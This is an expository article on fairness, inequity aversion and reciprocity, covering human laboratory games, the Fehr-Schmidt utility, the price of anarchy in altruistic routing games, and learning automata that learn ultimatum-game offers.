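# Fairness and Reciprocity as Learning Rules for Machines That Deal with Machines and People

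## Human fairness and reciprocity, and the measure of lost welfare

Social preferences depend on what others receive as well as on one's own payoff. Economists infer them from laboratory games played for real money, in which people turn down unfair offers, return kindness and pay to punish those who benefit from others' contributions without contributing themselves. Groups that behave this way often earn more than purely selfish players would, even though such behaviour looks like an error under the textbook economic model, which assumes that each person pursues only material gain.

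Computer scientists have therefore tried to build fairness and reciprocity into artificial agents, which are programs that choose their own actions and deal with other programs or with people. In their 2008 overview, *Fairness in multi-agent systems*, de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck argued that agents built to act on calculated self-interest may clash with their human partners' expectations and so fail to reach their goals.

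### Games and the prisoner's dilemma

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided players may randomise. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody, and the usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and their payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first.

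| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defecting is therefore better whatever the partner does, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players would earn three times as much if both cooperated. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off when all do so.

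Other payoffs would also work if they met the general conditions given in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026). The temptation to defect (here 5) must exceed the reward for mutual cooperation (3), which must exceed the payoff of mutual defection (1), which must be at least the exploited cooperator's payoff (0). Twice the reward (6) must also exceed the sum of the temptation and the exploited cooperator's payoff (5), so that two players who take turns exploiting each other do worse than two who always cooperate.

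### What people do in the laboratory

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, and a proposer who knows this offers the smallest amount possible. Actual proposers usually offer much more, and responders reject some positive offers. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40 percent, with 16 percent of offers rejected. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, collected a smaller set of studies, in which 71 percent of 875 offers were between 40 and 50 percent of the sum and fewer than 4 percent were below 20 percent. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005),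 in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, report that students reject an offer of 20 percent about half the time.

The pattern persists with larger sums. When Lisa Cameron had Indonesian subjects divide a sum worth three months' income, 57 percent of the offers were still between 40 and 50 percent of the total. Studies disagree on whether higher stakes slightly raise or lower offers. Henrich and colleagues report that proposers offer slightly more at high stakes, while the pooled data of Oosterbeek and colleagues show that proposers offer a smaller share, and responders reject fewer offers, as the sum grows.

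The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to groups. In a common version, four people receive 20 tokens each, and every token put into a shared project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Giving a token therefore costs the giver 0.6 tokens and brings the group 1.6. Each member earns most by giving nothing, whatever the others do, but each ends with 32 tokens if all give everything and only 20 if nobody gives.

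Students who play once give 40 to 60 percent of what they have on average, though most give either everything or nothing. When the same group plays repeatedly, contributions fall. In the twelve sets of results that Fehr and Schmidt compiled, 73 percent of 1,042 subjects gave nothing in the last round.

In experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, people contributed more when they could punish each other. Players saw what the others had given and could then pay to reduce the others' earnings. In the last round, about 80 percent of subjects contributed everything. The same people had mostly given close to nothing in the version without punishment. If all players were selfish, none would pay to punish, and the option would make no difference.

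In prisoner's dilemma experiments published in 2005, Pedro Dal Bó randomly determined after each round whether a pair would play again, and people cooperated more when another round was more likely. The order of moves also affects cooperation. Fehr and Schmidt cite two Japanese-led studies in which the second player saw the first player's choice before moving. First movers cooperated far more often than in the simultaneous game, and second movers often returned the cooperation.

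These figures come mainly from university students. Henrich and colleagues took the ultimatum game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers, with stakes of at least a day's wage. Mean offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum, among the Quichua of Ecuador and the Machiguenga of Peru, to 57 percent in Lamalera, Indonesia. Responders varied even more. The Machiguenga rejected one offer out of 21, although most were low. The Hadza of Tanzania rejected 43 percent of offers of a fifth of the sum or less. Two groups in Papua New Guinea, the Au and the Gnau, rejected offers above half nearly as often as offers below half. In about half of the societies, responders behaved roughly as selfish players would, but no society's proposers commonly made the tiny offers that the selfish model predicts.

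Variation is just as wide when people can punish each other. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the four-player game described above for ten rounds with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. A punisher paid one token to remove three from another player. Mean contributions ranged from about 25 to 58 percent of the 20-token endowment without punishment, and from 29 to 90 percent with it. The range widened because players in some cities, including Muscat and Athens, also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Revenge seems to be part of the reason, since people punished in one round did more of this in the next. Such antisocial punishment was rare in Boston and Melbourne. Where it was common, punishment could have no effect on cooperation, while each token spent on it still reduced the group's total earnings by four.

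### The argument over rationality

A player who rejects 2 dollars out of 10 gives up money, and one who punishes a stranger in the last round pays for an improvement they will never enjoy. Many economists called this behavior irrational or blamed the experiments. Herbert Gintis recounts in *Homo reciprocans, Homo egualis, and Other Contributors to the Human Behavioral Repertoire*, a textbook chapter, that critics thought the subjects had not learned the game and were confused by the artificial setting. Confusion is a poor explanation of the punishment experiments because the same people gave almost nothing under one set of rules and almost everything under the other.

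The traveller's dilemma also counts against the charge. Two travellers separately name a value for lost luggage, up to 100 dollars. Both receive the lower figure, plus 2 dollars for the one who named it and minus 2 for the other. Naming a dollar less than the other traveller earns more than matching them, so strictly selfish reasoning leads both down to the minimum of 2 dollars. People name sums close to 100 dollars and, according to de Jong and colleagues, usually receive 90 dollars or more.

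Defenders of the subjects have given different answers. The simplest is that people maximise something other than their own money. In economics, a rational person has consistent preferences and picks the best option available, and those preferences can be about anything. Gintis equates rejecting an unfair offer with throwing out an ugly garment. The evidence for this answer comes from games that leave no room for later gain. In the dictator game, an ultimatum game in which the responder cannot reject the offer, students still give away 20 to 30 percent on average, although the most common gift is zero. Students offer 40 to 45 percent in the ultimatum game, which suggests that fear of rejection accounts for part of those offers. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of both games, raises this doubt about proposers. The doubt does not apply to responders, because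 someone who rejects money from an anonymous stranger in a single encounter has nothing to fear or gain.

Another explanation is that the behaviour is selfish, because it benefits the person over repeated dealings. A reputation for refusing bad offers brings better ones, and cooperating now encourages others to cooperate later. Dal Bó's result and the decline in contributions towards a known last round both fit this explanation well, but it does not account for one-shot rejections or last-round punishment. *Why social preferences matter* defines reciprocity in the strict sense as a response to friendly or hostile acts even when no material benefit can follow, which excludes retaliation for the sake of future gain.

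The remaining answer is that people learn rules of thumb in a life full of repeated encounters and carry them into the laboratory, where the reason for them no longer holds. According to Gintis, a subject treats the unfamiliar experiment as a familiar situation and acts accordingly. If so, small changes in how the experiment is described should have large effects, and they do. When proposer and responder play for rival teams, proposers offer much less and responders hardly ever refuse. When the proposer has earned the role, for example by winning a contest, concern for fairness weakens. Field data also support this explanation. Henrich and colleagues found that play often resembled everyday dealings, and that a society's involvement in markets and the local payoff to cooperation explained a good part of the differences between groups, while age, sex and wealth did not.

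If fairness in these games is a misfiring habit, it should fade with practice. In the ultimatum game, subjects who play repeatedly often show no systematic change, though the meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues did find somewhat higher offers from inexperienced players. In the public goods game giving does fade, but it would also fade if people were willing to contribute and tired of being exploited. The experiments therefore show that conscious calculation of future gain cannot fully explain the behavior. They do not settle whether people have a taste for fairness or a habit of it, and a taste that varies with context would produce much the same behavior as a habit.

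### The Fehr-Schmidt utility

Fehr and Schmidt gave the first answer its best-known mathematical form. They assume that some people are selfish and that the rest feel inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs. For player i in a group of n, with material payoffs x, the utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ / (n − 1)] · Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ / (n − 1)] · Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over all other players j. The first term is the player's own payoff. The second adds up how far others are ahead and multiplies it by α, the weight on disadvantageous inequity. The third does the same, with the weight β, for those who are behind, which is advantageous inequity. Dividing by n − 1 keeps the size of the group from inflating either term. The model assumes that β is at most α, because people mind being behind more than being ahead, and that β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5 a richer player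 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it to the poorer one; with β = 1 the player would burn a dollar just to shrink the lead. There is no upper limit on α. A person with α = 4 will give up one dollar to take 1.25 from somebody who is ahead.

In the ultimatum game, a responder offered a share s below one half gets utility s − α(1 − 2s) from accepting and 0 from rejecting. The responder therefore does better to reject when s is less than α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is a fifth of the sum for α = 1/3 and a third for α = 1, and it stays below one half however large α is.

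In the prisoner's dilemma above, the formula leaves mutual cooperation at 3, since neither player is ahead. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 5 − 5β, which is no better than 3 if β is at least 0.4. Two players who both meet that condition can sustain cooperation as an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, because a lone cooperator gets −5α. Fehr and Schmidt proposed a rough distribution of types to match the ultimatum data, in which 40 percent of people have β = 0.6 and the others 0.25 or less. With that distribution, both players in a random pair would have a high enough β only 16 percent of the time. Cooperation has better prospects if the players move in turn, because a purely selfish first mover who expects 40 percent of second movers to return cooperation earns 1.2 on average by cooperating, against 1 by defecting.

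The model's strength is that it also explains selfish behaviour. When nine proposers compete to have one responder accept their offer, the responder ends up with the entire sum after five or six rounds, however fair-minded the proposers are. No proposer can prevent the inequality alone, so each does better by winning. In the typical four-player public goods game without punishment (with a return of 0.5 per token), one free-rider is enough to make the others stop giving, and under the same distribution only about 2.6 percent of groups have no free-rider. With punishment, one member who has a high enough α and is willing to give if the rest do can hold the whole group to full contributions. The fit is still loose, because the model predicts that almost everyone gives nothing in the last round without punishment, but about a quarter of subjects gave something.

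### Reciprocity, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift

The Fehr-Schmidt formula depends only on payoffs, not motives. Reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, and people who reciprocate care about the other person's intentions. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher found that responders reject a split of 80 to 20 much more often if the proposer could have chosen an even split than if the only alternative was worse for the responder. The payoffs from the 80 to 20 split are the same in both cases, so inequity aversion alone cannot explain the difference.

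Matthew Rabin's 1993 model accounts for players' intentions. Utility includes the material payoff and a term that is essentially the product of two numbers, how kind a player believes the other is being and how kind the player's own act is. Each number is positive for a friendly act and negative for a hostile one, measured against an equitable payoff. The product is positive when the signs agree, so returning a favour and returning an injury both add to utility. The drawbacks are that utility depends on beliefs about intentions and that, as Fehr and Schmidt note, Rabin's version covers only two-person games in which both players choose at once. Falk and Fischbacher later extended the approach to games with several players and sequential moves. In their model, kindness depends on the result as well as the intention, and each person has their own weight for how strongly they want to reciprocate.

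A much simpler way to reciprocate is to follow a fixed rule. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, and it won. With the payoffs above, two players who use tit-for-tat earn 3 each in every round. Against a player who always defects, tit-for-tat earns 0 to the defector's 5 in the first round, and both earn 1 in every later round. Whether a player gains by exploiting the rule depends on the chance of another round. Permanent defection earns more than steady cooperation only if that chance is below one half. Alternating between defection and cooperation, which earns 5 every second round, does better than steady cooperation if the chance is below two thirds. Above two thirds, tit-for-tat is a best response to itself, so cooperation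 between two selfish players is an equilibrium.

Tit-for-tat handles mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, and the first retaliates in the round after that. Their payoffs then alternate between 5 and 0 until another mistake occurs, so each averages 2.5 per round instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats the last action after a good result (5 or 3) and changes it after a bad one (1 or 0). After the same mistake, the player who got 5 keeps defecting and the one who got 0 switches to defection. Both then receive 1 and switch, so cooperation returns two rounds after the mistake. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1993 that this recovery lets the rule overtake tit-for-tat in simulated populations whose members make errors. Returning to cooperation hurts the rule against a player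 who always defects, because it cooperates every second round and averages 0.5, while the defector averages 3.

### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

Comparing such remedies requires a measure of lost welfare. Welfare here means the sum of all players' material payoffs, excluding any fairness or altruism terms in their utilities. The price of anarchy, which Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1999, is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium. It is at least 1, and 1 means no loss. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the best outcome has welfare 3 + 3 = 6 and the only equilibrium has welfare 1 + 1 = 2, so the price of anarchy is 6/2 = 3. In the public goods game with 20 tokens each, it is 128/80 = 1.6.

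The price of stability is the same ratio computed for the best equilibrium. If a game has only one equilibrium, the price of stability equals the price of anarchy, and both are 3 in the example. They can differ when there are several equilibria. For the two inequity-averse players above, the price of stability is 1, while the price of anarchy is still 3.

Both measures depend on which payoff counts as zero. Adding 1 to every entry in the table lowers the price of anarchy from 3 to 2, although the players face the same choice. Both measures also assume that play settles at an equilibrium, which may never happen when the players are programs that learn. Researchers who train such programs usually report total reward instead, and compare it with what selfish learners obtain in the same game.

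### Learning agents and their test games

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error to choose actions that raise a numerical reward. The agent follows a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state of its environment, and it improves the policy by estimating how much reward each action will bring in the long run. In Q-learning, a standard method that Zheng and colleagues describe, these estimates stand in a table with one number for each action in each state. After every step the agent corrects the number for the action it has just taken:

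new estimate = (1 − η) · old estimate + η · (reward + γ · best estimate in the next state)

The learning rate η sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random. A selfish learner is an agent whose reward is only its own payoff. Selfish learners can still learn to cooperate. Zheng and colleagues report that two Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma arrive at win-stay, lose-shift when they give past experience enough weight and look far enough ahead, but that defection prevails when they ignore experience.

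Much of the work on machines uses sequential social dilemmas, which are games where players make many moves in a simulated world and cooperation is a pattern of behaviour rather than a single choice. Three of these games appear repeatedly in this work.

- **Cleanup.** Agents earn reward by eating apples in an orchard, but apples grow only while somebody keeps a nearby river free of waste. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent gains by leaving the work to the others.
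- **Harvest.** Agents again eat apples, and new ones grow faster where more apples remain close by; a patch that has been stripped bare never recovers. Each agent gains by picking quickly, and if all do so the orchard dies.
- **Coins.** A red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a small grid, and any coin earns its collector 1 point, but a coin of the other agent's colour costs that other agent 2. If both grab whatever is nearest they average nothing, whereas both profit if each takes only its own colour.

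A designer can build a human strategy into an agent of this kind at several points. The designer can change the reward, for example by adding the α and β terms of the Fehr-Schmidt formula, and let the agent learn as before. The designer can also program a strategy such as tit-for-tat directly. This is easy in the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is a single move, but in Cleanup someone must first work out which of many thousands of movements amount to defecting. A third option is to leave both reward and strategy open and build reciprocity into the rule that updates them, so that an agent gives its partner's reward more or less weight depending on how the partner behaves. Strategies and learning rules are not always distinct. Win-stay, lose-shift, for example, is both a strategy for the prisoner's dilemma and one of the simplest learning rules.

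## Altruistic players in routing games and the prisoner's dilemma

Having players care about each other's payoffs can reduce the losses from selfish play, but the effect depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, enough concern for the other player eliminates the loss. In routing games, such concern makes the best equilibrium better but can make the worst one worse.

### The prisoner's dilemma under three rules

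Suppose each player maximises 1 − a times their own payoff plus a times the other's. With the payoffs used above (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 if only one defects), cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 and defecting against one is worth 5 − 5a. Cooperating with a defector is worth 5a, and defecting against one is worth 1. The results below are for pure strategies, in which players do not randomise.

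If a is below 1/5, defection is still the better choice against any partner, and the price of anarchy stays at 3. Between 1/5 and 2/5, each player does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. In the equilibria, one player cooperates and the other defects, and their joint payoff is 5 out of a possible 6, so the price of anarchy is 6/5. Above 2/5, cooperation is the better choice whatever the partner does, and the price of anarchy is 1.

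In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) turn this threshold into a general measure. They add a multiple of total welfare to each player's payoff and find the smallest multiple that makes an outcome with the highest total welfare an equilibrium. Here that multiple is 2, which weights a player's own payoff and the other's 3 to 2, matching a = 2/5. Adding 1 to every payoff lowers the price of anarchy but leaves the multiple at 2. In the four-person public goods game with a return of 0.4 per token, the smallest multiple is 1, so members must value another member's token at least half as much as their own. In their model of the tragedy of the commons, where players overuse a shared resource, no multiple is large enough. The measure concerns only whether a good equilibrium exists, and bad ones may remain.

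Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, consider a large population that mixes selfish players, who maximise their own payoff, with altruists, who choose whichever action raises the average payoff. If a share u of the population cooperates, the average payoff with the numbers above is 1 + 3u − u². Altruists therefore always cooperate, and each additional altruist raises the average. Hill and colleagues prove that altruists can lower the average payoff only if its curve is convex, meaning that it bends upwards. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 22, 21, 20 and 1, in which a cooperator who meets a defector loses a great deal and mutual cooperation gains little. If at least 47 percent of the population are altruists, there is an equilibrium in which exactly 47 percent cooperate, and the average payoff is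 about 16, compared with 20 in an all-selfish population. This equilibrium is fragile, because one more cooperator makes cooperating better for every altruist.

Under inequity aversion, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at the same threshold, once β, the weight on advantageous inequity in the Fehr-Schmidt formula, reaches 2/5. Unlike under altruism, mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because an inequity-averse player who cooperates with a defector resents the other's gain, whereas an altruist takes some satisfaction in it.

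Reciprocity requires repeated play. Let δ be the discount factor, here the chance of another round. Suppose both players cooperate until somebody defects, and then both defect for good. Defecting at once earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ), while continued cooperation earns 3/(1 − δ), so cooperation is an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/2. Tit-for-tat requires δ to be at least 2/3. If δ is between 1/4 and 1/2, the threat of permanent defection can still keep the players taking turns, with one defecting while the other cooperates, for a joint payoff of 5 per round. But permanent defection by both is an equilibrium at every δ, since nobody gains by cooperating with a partner who will never respond.

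| Rule | Condition | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish play, one round | none | 3 | 3 |
| Altruism | a above 2/5 | 1 | 1 |
| Inequity aversion | β at least 2/5 | 1 | 3 |
| Reciprocity in repeated play | δ at least 1/2 | 1 | 3 |

### Why altruism can make traffic worse

In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads of a route, and the delay on each road grows with the number of players who use it. In a linear congestion game, the delay is a linear function of that number. Because players here want short delays instead of high payoffs, the price of anarchy is the total delay in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total delay.

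*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) gives each player a perceived cost of (1 − w) times their own delay plus w times everyone's total delay. At w = 1, a player counts others' delays as much as their own, which corresponds to a = 1/2 in the prisoner's dilemma. The threshold of a = 2/5 corresponds to w = 2/3.

Bilò (2013) reports in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* that selfish players have a price of anarchy of 5/2 and a price of stability of 1 + 1/√3, or about 1.58. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues found that the price of anarchy at altruism level w is (5 + 4w)/(2 + w), which rises to 3 at w = 1. The price of stability falls as w increases. Chen and colleagues show that it is at most 2/(1 + w), and it is exactly 1 at w = 1 because players who all want the lowest total delay have no reason to leave it. If players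 care more about others than about themselves, the price of anarchy rises beyond 3 and grows without limit as the weight on their own delay approaches zero.

Chen and colleagues show how this happens in a network with three drivers. Each driver has a main road and a side road. The delay on a main road is twice the number of its users, and the delay on a side road equals the number of its users. Each driver can go direct, using their own main road and side road, or take a detour, using the other two drivers' main roads and the next driver's side road. If all go direct, each has a delay of 2 + 1 = 3. If all take the detour, every main road has two users, and each driver has a delay of 4 + 4 + 1 = 9.

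| Who goes direct | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| Driver 1 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 27 |
| Drivers 1 and 2 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 21 |
| All three | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

When everyone is on the detour, a selfish driver 1 switches to the direct route and saves 1. Drivers 2 and 3 then gain by switching too, and the total falls to 9. A fully altruistic driver 1 has no reason to switch, because an extra delay of 1 for driver 3 would cancel the saving. Everyone staying on the detour is therefore an equilibrium for altruists, with a total three times the lowest possible. The only pure equilibrium for selfish drivers in this network is the best outcome.

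Selfish drivers get stuck on the detour if the delay on each main road equals the number of drivers using it. Each then has a delay of 5, which would fall to 2 if all took the direct route, but a driver who switches alone still has a delay of 5. The ratio of 5/2 between the detour and direct delays is the worst case. Altruism does not help here, because a single switch would raise the total delay from 15 to 16.

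The altruists in these examples have the right goal, but only one of them can change route at a time. In *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making*, Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2024) point out that if players decide separately, even the best choice of individual objectives lowers the price of anarchy only to about 2.012. They then let groups of up to k altruists change routes together, and the worst equilibrium improves as k grows. In the table, any two drivers who switch together reduce the total from 27 to 21, so pairs are enough to break the bad equilibrium.

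### Where altruism helps, hurts or changes nothing

Chen and colleagues compare linear congestion games with three other classes.

| Game | Price of anarchy, selfish | Price of anarchy, fully altruistic |
|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion | 5/2 | 3 |
| Fair cost-sharing, n players | n | no limit |
| Valid utility | 2 | 2 |
| Linear congestion, one resource each from a shared list | 4/3 | 1 |

In a fair cost-sharing game, the users of a facility split its fixed cost equally. Suppose two players share a facility that costs 4, and another that costs 1 is unused. A selfish player would move to pay 1 instead of 2, but the total cost would rise from 4 to 5 because the other player would still need the first facility. A player with w = 1/2 is indifferent, and a full altruist stays no matter how much the shared facility costs. Altruism again improves the best equilibrium, and the bound on the price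 of stability falls from 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n for selfish players to 1 for full altruists.

Valid utility games include problems such as where competing firms should locate their facilities. In these games, welfare depends only on which resources the players collectively choose, each extra resource adds less welfare as more are chosen, and every player earns at least as much as they add to total welfare. The price of anarchy is 2 for any mixture of altruism levels.

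Altruism helps when every player picks a single resource from the same list, as when people choose among machines to run their jobs. The price of anarchy is 4/(3 + w) if all players have the same level of altruism w. If half the players are full altruists and the rest are selfish, it is at most 1.2. A switch in this game affects only the users of two machines, and a full altruist switches whenever that reduces the total. These switches are enough to reach the best outcome because, when every player can use any machine, one player switching alone can improve any outcome that isn't already the best.

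The size of the players matters too. Bilò reports that Po-An Chen and David Kempe showed that the price of anarchy falls as altruism increases when traffic is made up of infinitely many drivers, each too small to affect congestion alone.

### Tribes and lone altruists

People often care about some players and not others. *The Impact of Tribalism on Social Welfare* (Han, Soloviev and Wang, 2019) models this with players who each minimise the total cost of their own tribe and ignore everyone else. The price of anarchy in linear congestion games is then 4, worse than with selfish players (5/2) or full altruists (3). A simpler game in the same paper shows why. One player can put a unit of effort into a friendship with either an outsider or a fellow tribe member. The friendship with the outsider would give each friend 2, and the one with the fellow member would give each friend 1. The tribe receives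 2 either way, so choosing the fellow member is an equilibrium, though it halves total welfare. A selfish player and a full altruist would both choose the outsider.

One altruist among selfish players can do a lot of good in some games. *Unilateral Altruism in Network Routing Games with Atomic Players* (Azad and Musacchio, 2011) studies two users who each send one unit of traffic to the same destination. Each has a direct link with no delay until it is almost full, when the delay climbs steeply to 0.1. Each can also send traffic over the other's link at an extra cost of 1 per unit. If both keep to their own links, each has a cost of 0.1. But a selfish user can remove the delay on their own link by sending a thousandth of their traffic over the other's, which doubles the other user's delay. The other user retaliates, and this escalates until almost half of all traffic crosses over and each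 user has a cost of about 0.6.

A user who gives the other's cost more than half the weight keeps all their traffic on their own link and never retaliates. The selfish user then sends only a thousandth of theirs across. The altruist's cost is 0.2 and the selfish user's is almost zero, so both are better off than before. The altruist's saving grows without limit as the crossing cost rises and the delay curve steepens, but it depends on the selfish user believing that the altruist will not retaliate. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a lone altruist raises the joint payoff from 2 to 5, but their own payoff falls from 1 to 0.

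### Smoothness and learning without regret

Most of these bounds come from an argument that Tim Roughgarden called smoothness. Take any two outcomes s and s*, and let each player in turn switch alone from their choice in s to their choice in s*. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if the costs that the switching players would pay always satisfy

Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s)

where Cᵢ is player i's cost, C is the total cost, and s₋ᵢ stands for the choices of everyone except i. Now let s be an equilibrium and s* the best outcome. No player gains by switching, so the total cost C(s) is at most the left-hand side. It follows that C(s) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s). If μ is below 1, rearranging gives a price of anarchy of at most λ/(1 − μ).

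For linear congestion games, it is enough to check roads whose delay equals the number of users. If a road has x users in s and y in s*, each player who switches to it has a delay of at most x + 1, so together these players contribute at most y(x + 1) to the left-hand side. When x and y are whole numbers, y(x + 1) is at most (5/3)y² + (1/3)x². The total delay on the road is y² in s* and x² in s, so λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, and the bound is 5/2.

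Chen and colleagues adapt the condition to altruists by adding w times the change in the other players' costs to the left-hand side. For linear congestion games at w = 1, this gives λ = 3 and μ = 0, so the bound is 3. A similar condition for tribes gives λ = 8/3 and μ = 1/3, so the bound is 4.

The argument needs only that players do no worse than if they had played their part in the best outcome, which can be true on average even if play never reaches equilibrium. A player's regret after many rounds is its average cost minus the average cost of the best single action in hindsight, with the other players' moves unchanged. A no-regret learner is one whose regret shrinks to zero or below. If all players learn in this way, summing the smoothness condition over the rounds shows that their average total cost is eventually at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum. For altruists, regret is measured in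 perceived cost.

In linear congestion games, the worst pure equilibrium reaches the bound, so no-regret learners do no worse than that equilibrium. They can do worse in the game where each player picks one machine. If m players choose at random among m identical machines, their expected total delay is 2m − 1, while the optimum is m. Random choice is an equilibrium at every level of altruism, so the improvement from 4/3 to 1 applies only to players who settle on definite choices.

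### Which equilibrium learners reach

Such bounds limit how bad an outcome can be, but the outcome learners actually reach can matter as much. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish no-regret learner ends up defecting in almost every round, even against tit-for-tat, because defecting would have raised its payoff by at least 1 each time it cooperated. Regret is calculated with the partner's past moves held fixed, so it leaves out the retaliation that constant defection would have brought. By the same reasoning, altruistic no-regret learners with *a* above 2/5 cooperate in almost every round.

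For inequity-averse players, the outcome depends on where they start. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, cooperating is worth more than defecting only if the partner cooperates at least six times out of seven. Two such players who begin by choosing at random and then adjust towards the better action will both end up defecting, even though the price of stability is 1.

Reciprocity has the same two ratios, but cooperation can be much easier to reach. Suppose a player and its partner each choose between always defecting and cooperating until the other defects. If the chance of another round is 0.9, conditional cooperation is better for the player as long as the partner has at least a 1 in 17 chance of choosing it too. If the chance of another round is 0.5, the player would have to be certain that the partner will choose it.

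## The ultimatum game: machines that learn to make fair offers

In the ultimatum game, every accepted offer produces the same total welfare because the two shares add up to the whole sum, so only a rejection loses welfare. Two selfish players can reach the best outcome by settling on a tiny offer, which makes the price of stability 1. But it is also an equilibrium for the proposer to offer nothing while the responder holds out for the entire sum. Both then earn zero, so the price of anarchy is unbounded. A more practical risk for a selfish program is that people will reject its offers.

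In *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008) tried to avoid this by giving agents the Fehr-Schmidt utility, called Homo Egualis in the paper. The agents then learn by trial and error which division gives them the highest utility.

### The rejection threshold

A responder with this utility rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), where α is the weight on disadvantageous inequity, because accepting it would yield negative utility and rejecting yields 0. De Jong and colleagues used α = 0.6, which gives a threshold of 0.6/2.2, or about 27 percent.

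A proposer who keeps a share k above 1/2 has utility k − β(2k − 1), or (1 − 2β)k + β. If β is above 1/2, utility falls as k rises, so the proposer does best by offering half, even to someone who cannot refuse. If β is below 1/2, utility rises with k, so the proposer keeps as much as the responder will allow, as a selfish proposer would, and the responder's α determines the offer.

De Jong and colleagues extended the game to n agents, who take shares one after another until the last one gets what is left. If the worst-off agent receives a share x, the others are ahead of it by a combined 1 − nx. By the same comparison, that agent accepts if x is at least α/(αn + n − 1). With α = 0.6, the minimum acceptable share is 15.8 percent for three agents and 4 percent for ten.

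### How the automata learn

Each learner is a continuous action learning automaton, a simple program that searches for the best number in a continuous range. Here the number is the amount it demands for itself. The automaton keeps a bell curve of possible demands with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In every round it tries two demands, the mean μ and a random draw x from the curve, and compares their utilities u:

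new μ = μ + λ · [u(x) − u(μ)]/σ · (x − μ)/σ

The mean moves towards x if x did better and away from it if x did worse. The learning rate λ was 0.05. The curve widens after a good draw far from the mean or a bad draw close to it, and narrows in the opposite cases. A constant pull also narrows it over time, so the automaton gradually stops exploring.

With β = 0.3 and a sum of 100, each extra unit that the proposer keeps adds 0.4 to its utility. The mean demand then rises by about 0.02 per round, so it takes roughly 1,100 rounds to climb from 50 to the responder's limit of 72.7. Just above that limit, the proposer's utility drops from 59 to 0. A demand drawn above the limit therefore lowers the mean demand and raises the offer.

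This sudden drop caused two problems. Some automata jumped to absurd demands, as low as minus a million, so de Jong and colleagues capped the difference in utility that could enter the update. An automaton could also get stuck if both of its demands earned 0, because equal payoffs gave it no direction to move in. They therefore added a rule that treats the lower demand as the better one in this case, so that a proposer whose offers keep failing learns to offer more.

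When learning began from a division that somebody rejected, the original automata stayed stuck, and those with the added rule all learned to demand nothing. De Jong and colleagues therefore started from an equal split or another acceptable division. Their experiments show that a threshold can keep offers from falling too low, but not that it can help a group recover from failed bargaining.

### Learned offers and human offers

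Each run lasted 10,000 rounds, and de Jong and colleagues repeated most set-ups 1,000 times. The last agent did not learn. It rejected whenever its utility fell below 0. In the table, α is 0.6 throughout.

| Agents | β | Can the last agent reject? | Predicted division | Average learned division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | no | 50 / 50 | 50.1 / 49.9 |
| 2 | 0.3 | no | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | yes | 72.7 / 27.3 | 72.3 / 27.7 |
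| 3 | 0.3 | yes | at least 15.8 each | 41 / 41 / 18 |
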